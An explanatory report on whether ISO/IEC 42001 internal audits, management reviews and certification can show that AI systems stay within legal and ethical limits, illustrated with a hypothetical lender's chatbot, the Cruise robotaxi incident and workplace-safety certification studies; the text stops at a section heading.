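# Whether internal audits and management reviews can verify that AI systems stay within ethical and legal bounds

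## Internal audit, management review and performance evaluation in AI management

In an internal audit, people who do not run an activity check whether it meets stated criteria, following a plan and documenting the results. In a management review, top management examines audit results, measurements and incidents on a schedule and records its decisions. Together with routine measurement and monitoring, the two make up performance evaluation, the part of a management system in which an organisation checks on itself. Manufacturers, hospitals and banks have long relied on such checks for product quality, safety and financial control. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence now rely on them too, but it is an open question whether the checks can show that an AI system stays within ethical and legal limits.

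The most prominent instructions for these checks are in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, issues computing standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National bodies republish the text, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is identical to the original.

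The standard covers the AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation directs its development or use of AI. This is easily confused with the AI system itself. If a bank runs a chatbot, the chatbot is the AI system, while the management system includes the rule that a compliance officer must approve changes to the chatbot and the folder of signed approvals. Checking the folder may or may not reveal anything about the chatbot.

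### An example: the lender's enquiry assistant

Suppose a lender's website has an enquiry assistant that handles one million conversations a month. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes each reply afresh. It must not misstate the terms of a loan, such as the interest rate or the fee for early repayment. It also must not discourage anyone from applying because of a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, sex or religion that the law forbids lenders to discriminate on.

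This hypothetical lender's situation is common. Customers phrase their questions in many different ways, the assistant's replies vary with the phrasing, and staff can read only a small fraction of those replies.

### The plan-do-check-act cycle

ISO's drafting rules (ISO, 2021) prescribe one clause structure for all standards that set requirements for management systems, so a quality or security manager will find the layout of ISO/IEC 42001 familiar. It follows an old management cycle, plan-do-check-act. The lender first plans by working out what could go wrong with the assistant, setting objectives and choosing controls, which are measures meant to keep a risk within limits, such as a filter or an approval step. It then runs the assistant with those controls in place. Clause 9 covers the checking stage, in which the lender measures, audits and reviews. Clause 10 covers the acting stage,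 in which it corrects the problems it found and uses those corrections in the next round of planning.

A weakness of the cycle is that staff check against the plan, so they can miss risks the plan leaves out. If nobody at the lender listed "discourages older applicants" as a risk, there will probably be no control or measurement for it, and an auditor working through the planned controls will have no particular reason to look for it. Incidents and complaints can reveal a missed risk, but only after the assistant has done some harm.

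### Clause 9: measurement, audit and review

Clause 9.1 covers monitoring and measurement. ISO defines measurement as determining a value, and monitoring as determining the status of a system, process or activity. Counting the misquoted interest rates in a weekly batch of conversations is measurement, while watching for a sudden rise in complaints is monitoring. The organisation must decide what to monitor and measure, which methods to use, when to do it and when to analyse the results. It must also keep documents as evidence of the results. The clause doesn't assign this work to a particular job title. At the lender, the team that runs the assistant would do most of it with help from risk specialists, using conversation logs, test scores and complaints.

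The organisation chooses what to measure. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, notes this freedom and calls the standard "light on detail". This is deliberate, because ISO's drafting rules forbid management system standards from including test methods or performance levels for an organisation's products and services. A lender could therefore measure only response times and customer satisfaction, keep its methods, dates and records in good order, and have no figures on misstated loan terms. An auditor could object only on the basis of the lender's own risk assessment and objectives, because clause 9.1 does not list required measurements.

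The word "performance" is also ambiguous. In a note to the definition, ISO explains that it covers both the results of using AI systems and the results of the management system, and leaves the reader to tell from context which is meant. The last sentence of clause 9.1 asks the organisation to evaluate the performance of the management system. But when NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared a final draft of the standard with its own AI risk framework, it matched clause 9.1 to an outcome in which organisations monitor the AI system's behaviour in production. The clause can therefore be read as a duty to monitor what the AI does, but a less careful organisation can read it as a duty to monitor its own procedures.

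Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals, which the organisation sets itself. Auditors must determine whether the management system conforms to the organisation's own requirements and to the standard, and whether staff have effectively implemented and maintained it. The organisation must define each audit's objectives, criteria and scope, and choose auditors so as to ensure objectivity and impartiality. Any records, interviews, observations or test results relevant to the criteria can serve as evidence. The auditors report to the relevant managers, and the organisation keeps documents showing that it carried out the audit programme and what the auditors found.

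The law enters an audit under clause 9.2 only indirectly, because neither of the clause's two criteria is the law itself. Top management must adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements, and a lender can write the statutory ban on discouraging applicants into its own rules so that auditors can check against it. The word "effectively" can also bring the law in, because effectiveness in the standard includes the extent to which an organisation achieves its planned results. If the lender has set an objective that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 misstates a loan term, an audit of effectiveness must check whether the lender met it. Without such an objective, the audit can be limited to paperwork.

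Clause 9.3 gives the management review to top management, the people who direct and control the organisation at the highest level. Where the management system covers only part of an organisation, the term means those who direct that part, so at a large lender the reviewer may be the head of consumer loans and not the chief executive. The reviewers must consider:

- what became of the actions from earlier reviews
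- relevant changes inside and outside the organisation, including changes in what interested parties need and expect
- trends in nonconformities and corrective actions, in measurements and in audit results
- opportunities for improvement

Management reviewers work from summaries prepared by others, and seldom from the conversations themselves. The review must produce decisions about improvements and any changes to the management system, and the organisation must document the results. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025) lists monitoring and event logs, internal audit reports and management review outputs among the documents an organisation would typically hold.

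### One internal audit, step by step

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011, 2026) is the general handbook for this work. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the audit criteria are met. Here is how such an audit might go at the lender, with invented numbers.

The auditors first set the scope of the audit, which covers the enquiry assistant, the two teams that run it, and the months from January to March. The assistant held three million conversations in those months.

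The auditors next choose the audit criteria, which are the requirements they will compare the evidence against. ISO allows criteria to come from laws, contracts, industry standards and the organisation's own policies. The auditors pick two of the lender's rules. The first is that a compliance officer must sign the test report before any change to the assistant's instructions goes live. The second is that the assistant must state loan terms as they appear in the current price list.

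Audit evidence means records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified. The auditors collect the change log, the signed test reports and the stored conversations, and interview the engineers and the compliance officer. An engineer's remark that "we always get the signature" is a lead, which becomes useful evidence when the auditors can check it against the dates on the documents.

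ISO says that auditors work from samples because an audit has limited time and resources, and that how they sample affects how much confidence their conclusions deserve. In statistical sampling, auditors select items at random, so they can calculate the uncertainty in their results. In judgement-based sampling, they use their experience to pick the items that concern them. *Internal audit sampling methods that pass certification*, Effivity's guide for practitioners, says that internal audits usually use judgement-based sampling and that this method gives no statistical estimate of uncertainty. At the lender, the auditors review 12 of the 40 logged changes to the assistant's instructions, favouring those that affect fees and interest, and read 60 conversations that mention early repayment.

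Two of the 12 changes went live before the compliance officer signed. Each is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. If the criterion had been a statute, the usual word would have been non-compliance. All 60 conversations state the terms correctly, so the auditors record conformity on the second criterion. Both results are audit findings. The audit conclusion is the overall result the auditors reach after weighing the findings against the audit's objectives.

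Two late signatures prove that the lender broke its approval rule, and further sampling could not change that. The 60 clean conversations are much weaker evidence, because they make up 0.002 per cent of the quarter's total and the auditors chose them by hand.

Under clause 10.2, the lender must first control and correct the nonconformity and deal with its consequences. It belatedly tests the two changes, finds that one garbled the description of a repayment fee, and writes to the customers who saw it. Then it considers corrective action, which ISO defines as action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity and prevent recurrence. The cause is a release tool that lets engineers publish without a signature. The lender checks the other 28 changes for the same fault, alters the tool to block unsigned releases, and later confirms that the block works. Confirming this matters because, as ISO notes,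 controls may not always have the effect that people intended or assumed.

In this story, an audit of signatures led to the discovery of an error in the assistant's behaviour that 60 correct conversations had not revealed. Process checks can help uncover such errors, but a test report can also have every signature in place when the test itself examined the wrong thing.

The work programme determines how much of an audit examines an AI system's behaviour. *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, by Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues, includes a sample programme from Spain's institute of internal auditors that pairs each control with an audit procedure. For example, to check that qualified people hold defined roles, the auditor reviews job descriptions and CVs. The governance procedures are mostly of this kind. Other parts of the programme cover data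 quality, performance measurement and algorithmic bias, which bring the auditor closer to examining what the system does.

### Audit, test, evaluation, verification and certification

Writers on AI use these five words loosely, and an organisation can easily present one as another. At the lender, they differ as follows.

| Activity | What people examine | What they have at the end |
|---|---|---|
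| Test | The assistant's replies to chosen inputs | A pass, a failure or a score |
| Evaluation | Test scores or other measurements, set against a criterion | A judgement, such as "the error rate is acceptable" |
| Verification, in the engineer's sense | Whether the assistant meets its written specification | A statement for each specified requirement |
| Audit | Evidence on stated criteria, often records of how people run the assistant | Findings and a conclusion |
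| Certification | The lender's management system, through an outside body's audit | A certificate of conformity to the standard |

AI researchers also use "evaluation" for a whole battery of tests on a model, which blurs the first two rows.

ISO/IEC 42001 treats internal audit and verification of AI systems separately. The main text requires internal audits, while verification appears in Annex A, a list of reference controls. Under control A.6.2.4, an organisation defines and documents its verification and validation measures and the criteria for using them, where validation means confirming that the system suits its intended use. In both the original standard and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, an organisation need not use every control in the annex, but it must justify any it leaves out.

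Audits also differ by who conducts them. An internal, or first-party, audit is one that an organisation conducts itself or has someone conduct on its behalf, so an audit by a consultancy that the lender hires is still internal. In a second-party audit, a customer audits a supplier. Independent bodies, such as certification companies and regulators, conduct third-party audits. Certification requires a third-party audit, and Standards Australia points out that the standard itself does not cover the arrangements for certification. A certificate shows only that a management system conforms to the standard, though many readers assume it covers more.

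### The Three Lines Model

In a large organisation, several departments check the same AI system, and their roles are usually described using the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for internal auditors. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, the current version of the model dates from 8 July 2026 and replaces an earlier position paper.

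*The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* describes the first line as management and operational staff, who own risks and manage them through daily activities and controls. The second line consists of specialised risk functions, which supply expertise, monitor, and challenge the managers. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent, objective assurance, meaning an evidence-backed conclusion that a claim about controls or behaviour is true. At the lender, the product team that runs the assistant is the first line, the compliance and model-risk staff are the second, and the audit department is the third.

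The first two lines thus do most of the measuring under clause 9.1, and the auditors in the third often judge others' measurements instead of making their own. The model also comes from a different reporting tradition than the ISO standard. Clause 9.2 requires only that audit results reach the relevant managers, while the professional rules that Tortosa Illana and colleagues cite require the head of internal audit to report results to the board and senior management.

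### Three meanings of "verify"

If the lender's board asks whether anyone has verified that the assistant stays within its limits, a truthful "yes" could mean any of three things.

A finding that an AI system stayed within bounds could mean that people followed the process: the compliance officer signed the test reports, the reviewers read their weekly batch, and top management met and minuted its decisions. Records can settle this, often conclusively, and audit vocabulary was made for this kind of claim. But the claim doesn't cover what the assistant told customers.

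A finding that an AI system stays within ethical and legal bounds could mean that examiners reviewed a number of conversations, or ran a number of tests, and found no violations. This describes the system's behaviour only in the cases they examined. How strong this evidence is depends on how many cases there were, how the examiners chose them, and whether they would have recognised a violation.

Verification could also mean showing, with a stated degree of confidence, that the violation rate is below a chosen ceiling, *p*₀. The violation rate, *p*, is the share of a system's uses in which its behaviour breaks a given limit. If *V* of the assistant's *N* conversations in a month misstate a loan term, then *p* = *V*/*N*. If *N* is one million, a ceiling of one in 1,000 still allows nearly 1,000 misinformed customers a month, and a ceiling of one in 10,000 allows nearly 100. Discouragement needs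 its own rate and ceiling, because an assistant can quote every fee correctly and still steer some people away.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not settle which meaning applies. Clause 8.3 tells organisations to carry out their plan for treating AI risks and to "verify its effectiveness", but gives no method or threshold. The lender's two limits are absolute, so the assistant must not misstate terms at all. Claiming that the rate of misstatements is below some ceiling above zero, however low, is weaker than claiming there are none, but much stronger than what most audit reports attempt.

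## What an audit of a management system shows about the AI system's behaviour

Suppose the lender's auditors return in July and find nothing wrong. A compliance officer signed every change to the enquiry assistant before it went live, reviewers read their weekly batches, and engineers kept a filter running that compares each quoted interest rate with the price list. The board would like to conclude that the assistant stayed within its legal and ethical limits from April to June. That conclusion needs four premises:

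1. The controls address the right risks.
2. The controls operated throughout the period.
3. When the controls operate, the assistant's replies stay within bounds.
4. The evidence that the auditors sampled is representative.

The auditors can conclude that the assistant's replies stayed within legal and ethical bounds all quarter only if the controls operated, the controls work when they operate, and the lender picked the right risks for them to guard against. The auditors also need a representative sample, because they left most of the records unopened. If any of these premises is missing, the conclusion does not follow from the audit, though it may still be true, since an assistant with no controls could behave well for three months.

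### What the auditors test and what they assume

Auditors are best placed to test whether the controls operated. The filter writes a log entry whenever it checks a reply, so an auditor can detect an outage from a gap in the log, and a missed approval from a signature dated after a release. Human controls are harder to test. If the compliance officer signed eleven test reports within four minutes, the records still contain eleven valid approvals, and an auditor would have to notice the times to suspect that nobody read the reports.

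Auditors can only partly test whether the lender chose the right risks. Experienced auditors will ask about obvious omissions, but they start from the lender's own list. Suppose that list omits the risk that the assistant invents concessions, and the assistant tells a customer in financial difficulty that they can take a three-month payment holiday, which the lender does not offer. The reply quotes no interest rate, so the filter lets it through.

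Auditors mostly rely on other people to establish whether the controls work. They confirm that the lender tested the filter and that the filter reached the lender's pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is catching 95 per cent of wrong rates, and the assistant drafts a wrong rate in one conversation in 500. In a month of one million conversations, it drafts 2,000 wrong rates. The filter stops 1,900 of them, and 100 reach customers. That is one in 10,000 conversations, which narrowly misses a target of fewer than one in 10,000, even though the filter runs exactly as the documents describe. An auditor who examined only the filter's log and test report would record conformity.

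There are few enough approvals that the auditors could read every record, so it is easy to get a representative picture of them. A representative sample of conversations depends on random selection, but the earlier audit used 60 hand-picked ones.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the board is 95 per cent sure that the controls operated and 95 per cent sure that the evidence is representative, but only 70 per cent sure that the lender chose the right risks and 70 per cent sure that the controls work. If the four judgements are independent, the chance that all the premises hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44 per cent. Even if checking more signatures made the board certain that the controls operated, this would rise only to 47 per cent. Raising the board's confidence that the controls work from 70 to 95 per cent would increase it to 60 per cent.

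The independence assumption is probably too harsh. A lender that keeps careful records may well be careful about its risk list and its filter too, in which case the chance that everything holds is higher than 44 per cent, though it can't exceed the 70 per cent given to the least certain premises. Much of the case for management systems depends on this correlation between good administration and good results, which researchers have measured in workplace safety.

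### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certification makes it more serious to infer wrongly from a management system how an AI system behaves, because customers see the certificate but seldom the audit behind it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets the rules for companies that issue certificates against ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) assesses certification companies, and its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) sets out the requirements of both standards clause by clause.

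The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the certifier's auditors review the management system's design on paper, including the AI policy and the risk assessment. In stage 2, they check whether the organisation has put that design into practice and keeps to its own policies, objectives and procedures. Sigman (2025), a manager at the certification firm Schellman, writes in *ISO 42001* that stage 1 takes one or two days and stage 2 takes roughly one to three weeks. The certificate then lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year in between. Every surveillance audit must cover the organisation's internal audits and management reviews, so the certifier relies partly on the organisation's checks of itself.

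Under the rules, certifiers must ensure that the organisation's risk assessment adequately reflects its activities and that it has used the assessment to identify the controls it needs. A certifier who noticed that the lender's assessment left out the risk of invented concessions could object.

The rules for certifiers require less checking of whether the controls work. The general rulebook lists interviews, observation of processes and review of documents as ways to obtain evidence. Certifiers may use other methods, but the rules do not require them to put questions to the AI system and grade its answers. The closest requirement is an audit objective in ISO/IEC 42006, under which certifiers determine whether the organisation has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. As in an internal audit, this covers the assistant's replies only if the lender has set an objective about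 them.

Certifiers must tell the client at the closing meeting that the audit evidence came from a sample, which introduces some uncertainty. The audit report must also include a disclaimer about sampling, but the certificate that customers see need not.

One purpose of the audit is to determine whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal and contractual requirements. A note adds that "a management system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit". The certifier therefore judges whether the lender has a sound way of keeping to lending law, but does not undertake to determine whether the assistant broke that law in May.

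ISO requires each certificate to state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services", and the lender may not use the certification mark in a way that suggests the assistant itself passed. Organisations that want a mark for an AI product need a separate scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certification. ISO allows such a scheme to draw on the management system certificate to avoid repeating tests. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, a document in which the organisation lists the controls it uses and justifies those it leaves out. Customers can ask for that document to see what the certifier covered.

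Two recent papers on regulation reach the same conclusion. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001 with NIST's framework and with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and notes that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. It contrasts the standard with the German research organisation Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue, a detailed questionnaire that assessors use to analyse the technical properties of a single AI application.

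So certifying the management system does not establish how the AI system behaves. Auditors can infer much more reliably from the behaviour back to the management system. If the assistant misquotes a rate, at least one of the four premises is false, and auditors can look for which one. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant parts of the management system.

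### The Cruise robotaxi and CEDAR-42001

In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi stopped and then, while the pedestrian was still underneath, began a pullover manoeuvre that engineers had programmed for use after collisions. Its software had lost track of the pedestrian, and remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre was over. Investigators later found failings in how Cruise communicated and reported the incident.

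Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, used this case to try out a method for getting more information from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. They broke clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 audit questions. For each question, an assessor codes the evidence, and a fixed set of 26 rules turns the coding into a finding, such as conformity or a major nonconformity. The assessor then gives the practice five scores from 0 to 4, for how far it is traceable, put into operation, monitored, improved over time, and coordinated across the parts of the system. These scores do not change the finding. The assessor also notes which part of the machine or the organisation the practice concerns, such as sensing, decision-making, human supervision or governance.

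Surve and colleagues call a practice "high-assurance" if its scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination average at least 2.5. A written procedure that staff follow can conform to the standard and still average well below 2.5 if nobody measures whether it works.

The test of the method used documents written for Meridian Robotics, an invented company that runs autonomous mobile robots. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions (89.9 per cent), and 49 of those 143 conforming practices (34.3 per cent) were high-assurance. The documents described a well-tested emergency stop, but they also showed that the company did not monitor how its AI models performed in service and had not fully checked a perception model bought from a supplier. A company can therefore satisfy about nine in ten requirements without monitoring its models in service.

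Meridian also had seven major nonconformities. Under the certification rules, a certifier must verify that a client has corrected such failures before granting a certificate, so Meridian would not have passed as it stood. The 34.3 per cent figure depends on a threshold that the researchers chose, and it ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent when they tried four alternatives. The researchers wrote the company's documents themselves, so neither percentage measures how common the problem is in real firms.

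The researchers also acknowledge that "high assurance" is a grade for a management practice, based on audit evidence, and they do not claim to measure how the deployed system behaves. Even the 49 top-scoring practices give no direct information about what a robot does when someone steps in front of it. The assessor also assigned 127 of the 159 questions to governance, leaving only 32 for all the layers from sensors to human supervision.

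The Cruise assessment used public records, which contained enough evidence to answer 51 questions. Fifty of the answers were nonconformities, clustered in governance, perception, decision-making and human supervision. These areas need different repairs, which a bare list of failed clauses would not separate. For example, a company that failed to disclose an incident properly needs new reporting rules, while a taxi that loses track of a person needs better tests of its perception software.

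The count of 50 failures out of 51 may partly reflect the source material, because accident investigators write about what went wrong and seldom document routine work that went right. Surve and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that both the coding and its interpretation came from the same records. The exercise does not show that an auditor would have found the problem in September 2023.

An ordinary audit probably would not have found the fault. The taxi was programmed to pull over, and it did. Auditors who checked that engineers had specified, approved and released the manoeuvre could have found every record in order. The mistake was to assume that outputs stay within bounds when the safeguards operate, and perhaps also to choose the wrong risks, if nobody had planned for a person trapped under the vehicle. Only someone who tested the taxi's response to that situation, or thought to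 ask about it, could have found the fault beforehand.

### Audits of the model, its surroundings and its governance

One remedy is for audits to examine the AI system's behaviour more directly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort audits at the companies that build the most advanced models into three levels in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They use "system-level" for the technical and organisational arrangements around a model, such as logs and incident response. The lender examples in this table are additions to their scheme.

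| Level | What auditors examine | An example at the lender | How fast findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | What the model does and could do, and whether filters hold up under attack | Ask trick questions about fees and grade the replies | Fast |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | Plant a wrong rate and see whether anyone gets an alert | At a medium pace |
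| Governance | Who decides, who oversees, and how concerns reach the top | Find out whether the compliance officer can really block a release | Slowly |

Model-level audits are the most direct because auditors examine the source of the risk. They are also the most expensive, since they need scarce specialists and repeated testing, and they can delay releases. Their findings go out of date fastest, as developers change the models and users discover new ways around the safeguards. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company that audits its models once a year would see three releases between audits. The researchers judged speed and cost from the literature on auditing and AI safety, and nobody has measured either.

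System-level audits have the advantage of testing controls in live operation. An auditor who plants a wrong rate in the lender's records learns whether the alarm works, which reading the alarm's specification would not establish. The test does not show how often the assistant produces wrong rates when nobody has planted one. Gomez and colleagues make this point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that users craft to get round a model's safeguards. They say a system-level audit assesses whether the company would detect and contain jailbreaks, but not how often they succeed.

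Governance-level audits are cheap, because auditors can do most of the work through interviews and documents, and their results last, because companies seldom change who holds authority. But documented controls may not operate, as Gomez and colleagues illustrate with the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax. The company had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An auditor could have discovered this by comparing the list of known vulnerabilities with the state of the servers. The failure at Cruise was different, because its taxi did what its engineers had programmed it to do.

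An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is largely a governance-level audit, with some system-level work depending on how far the auditors go beyond documents. Its findings are therefore durable, but they are easy to misread as lasting evidence of how the system behaves. For example, a finding that the lender's compliance officer can block a release may stay true for years, but what it implies about this month's replies changes whenever the lender's supplier updates the language model.

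Gomez and colleagues favour combining the levels, so that checks at one level can reveal weaknesses at another. The lender could conduct an annual audit of who approves what, plant an error every few months, and run a new set of test questions after every change of model. Only the test questions directly check whether the controls keep the replies within bounds, and they are the check that a management system audit is most likely to leave to the product team.

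### Safety records of certified workplaces

A defender of management systems could reply that auditors need not establish every premise if organisations with audited systems get better results. Workplace safety is a good field for testing this claim, because insurers and government agencies count injuries at both certified and uncertified workplaces. The main standard there was OHSAS 18001, the basis for today's ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required organisations to set up processes and procedures.

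The most favourable result comes from the United States. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in the two groups over the same years. This difference-in-differences design removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time. They estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent. They also found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones.

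The selection effect, in which safer workplaces are the ones that apply for certification, may fully explain why certified workplaces in Denmark had a lower risk of severe accidents. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management systems with 12,297 that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification, and it was 15 per cent lower three years after. The researchers found no overall fall in reportable accidents. But Dyreborg and colleagues point out that the adopters may also have made their improvements while preparing for the certificate, in which case a before-and-after comparison would miss some of the management system's effect.

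In Alberta, Canada, employers whose safety management systems pass an audit receive a Certificate of Recognition, and they can earn a discount of up to 20 per cent on their workers' compensation premiums if they also reduce their claim costs. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018), in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*, used matching and difference-in-differences on data from 2001 to 2015. Certified firms had a 14 per cent lower rate of injuries that kept workers off work. Their rate of disabling injuries, which also includes injuries to workers who stay on with lighter duties, was only 3 per cent lower. Because the discount depends on claim costs, firms have a reason to give injured workers modified jobs, so that the same injury no longer counts as lost time. McLeod and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the 14 per cent difference.

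In the Alberta audits, firms with lower scores tended to have more injuries. Among employers with up to ten workers, however, neither the certificate nor the score was associated with injuries. These small firms largely accounted for a cluster of audit scores near 100 per cent, and scores cannot be used to distinguish good firms from bad ones when almost every firm gets full marks. McLeod and colleagues conclude that the audits were effective at identifying safer firms, but they advise caution about inferring that certification made the firms safer.

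The smaller studies are inconclusive. *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* followed three certified and three uncertified companies in Iran. Safety improved at one of the certified companies, and the statistical tests did not confirm an effect of certification, but six companies are too few to rule one out. *Enhancing OSH Performance* found better safety figures at organisations certified to ISO 45001 than at uncertified ones, but this comparison alone cannot show whether the difference comes from the standard or from the kind of organisation that adopts it.

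The larger studies suggest that certified workplaces are somewhat safer on average, by about 14 to 20 per cent on the main measures, but their findings differ on whether certification is the cause. This hardly matters to a buyer choosing between two suppliers, because a certificate that only identifies the safer firm is still useful. A regulator who wants to make certification compulsory needs to know the cause, because forcing careless firms to obtain certificates would achieve little if certified workplaces are safer only because safer firms are more likely to seek certification.

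Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001, one that tracks how AI systems behave at certified and uncertified organisations. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score the risks of AI systems, cites two empirical studies of organisations that implemented the standard, in logistics and in clinical settings. The gains they report include resilience, reputation and customer trust, all of which could improve at a lender whose AI assistant misquotes its fees. One reason for the apparent lack of a study of AI behaviour is that the standard dates from December 2023, and Dyreborg and colleagues needed three years of accident data after each certification. A bigger obstacle is that no insurer or statistics office counts misquoted fees at every lender the way they count injuries.

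The safety results may also carry over poorly to AI systems. Engineers know what a guard will do when a factory follows its procedure and fits one to a saw, but if the lender follows its procedure and adds a line to the assistant's instructions, nobody can be sure how the replies will change until someone tries it. An audit of whether people followed the procedure could therefore achieve more in the factory, where it was already fairly safe to assume that controls work when people apply them.

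If the American result did carry over in full, and certification cut the lender's errors by 20 per cent, customers would receive 80 wrong rates a month instead of 100. That is a good reason to adopt a management system. But the lender could not tell from the certificate whether the number was 80, 100 or 1,000. It would have to examine the replies to find out.

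## Legal limits: which can be checked, which calculated and which need judgement

How hard it is for an auditor to decide whether an AI system breaks the law depends on the legal duty. Some duties can be checked against records, such as whether a lender gave customers a notice, kept its logs for the required period, or entered a system in a public register. For others, the auditor must calculate a figure, such as the share of applicants from each ethnic group whom a scoring tool accepts. The rest need judgement, because the law uses words like "reasonable", "appropriate" or "justified", and somebody has to decide whether the facts fit them.

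A reviewer can check whether a reply misstated the lender's early repayment fee by comparing it with the price list, then count the violations to get the rate. The lender's other limit requires the reviewer to judge from tone and emphasis whether a reply would discourage an older person from applying. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations and each flags ten for discouragement, but they agree on only four. The violation rate is 4 in 1,000 if both reviewers must agree and 16 in 1,000 if one is enough, and reading more conversations would not close that gap.

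### The duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, credit-scoring tools and the safety components of some regulated products. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides these duties into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and matches them with 66 activities that an assessor could carry out. Of these activities, 53 are "controls", which check governance, documents and procedures, and 13 are "tests", which examine how a system behaves or performs.

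Even the tests often examine the system only indirectly. The assessor examines whether anyone does red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and verifies that someone applies fairness metrics across protected groups. An assessor could tick off both by reading a report, whatever its results.

Buscemi and colleagues have no separate class for judgement, but some of the activities they list clearly need it. One of the 53 controls is to assess whether the system's design "aligns with fundamental rights", which an auditor cannot settle by checking documents. For five of the Act's duties, the table below separates what an auditor can check, what they can calculate and what they have to judge. The three-way division and most of the examples are this report's additions to their mapping.

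| Duty | Check a record | Calculate a figure | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A dated list of risks, with an owner for each | Incidents per 10,000 uses | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data governance (Article 10) | A description of where the data came from | Each group's share of the data | Whether the data represent the people the system will affect |
| Record-keeping (Articles 12 and 18) | Logs for the whole period | The share of events missing from the logs | Whether the logs hold enough detail to investigate a complaint |
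| Human oversight (Article 14) | A named person with authority to override the system | The share of wrong outputs that the person catches | Whether the oversight is meaningful |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | A signed test report | The error rate | Whether the error rate is low enough for the intended use |

Most duties involve checking, calculation and judgement, so the finding "conforms to Article 10" is ambiguous. An auditor might record it because the dataset description is well written, without having counted anyone in the data.

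Calculating a figure also depends on earlier judgements about what to count. Buscemi and colleagues tried their mapping on a system at the vehicle maker Scania that monitors connected vehicles' internal networks for cyberattacks. Under "bias in data", they recorded that the data contained a balanced mix of attacks. Checking that balance is sensible for an attack detector, but it has nothing to do with discrimination against people. A hiring tool would need a different count under the same heading.

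### Duties of care

One example of a duty that depends on judgement comes from New York's state courts. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses the courts' rules and guidance on AI, including a model rule that took effect in June 2026 and that individual judges may adopt. Anyone who files a document written with AI's help must "carefully review" it and make sure it cites no invented cases.

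Checking for invented cases is a record check, because a lawyer can look up each citation in a legal database. Omissions are much harder to find. If the AI system missed a precedent that decides the matter, nothing in the draft shows this, and the lawyer would have to redo the research to discover it.

How much review counts as careful should depend on how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Williams found that existing studies measure particular tools' failure rates at single points in time, but don't grade the severity of the errors or measure how easily people detect them. Without those figures, courts and bar associations rely on training, checklists, review duties and approvals.

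Such substitutes appeal to auditors too, because they leave records. But a training certificate doesn't show that a lawyer reviewed a particular filing carefully, just as the compliance officer's eleven signatures in four minutes don't show that anyone read the test reports.

The lender could do better by planting errors to measure the compliance officer's detection rate, which is the right quantity for judging reasonable care. If its auditors slipped 20 mistakes into test reports over a year and the officer caught 12, the rate would be 60 per cent. The auditors would still have to judge whether that amounts to reasonable care, which depends on how much harm the missed mistakes could do and what a more thorough review would cost.

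### Article 17 and Annex VI: how providers assess themselves

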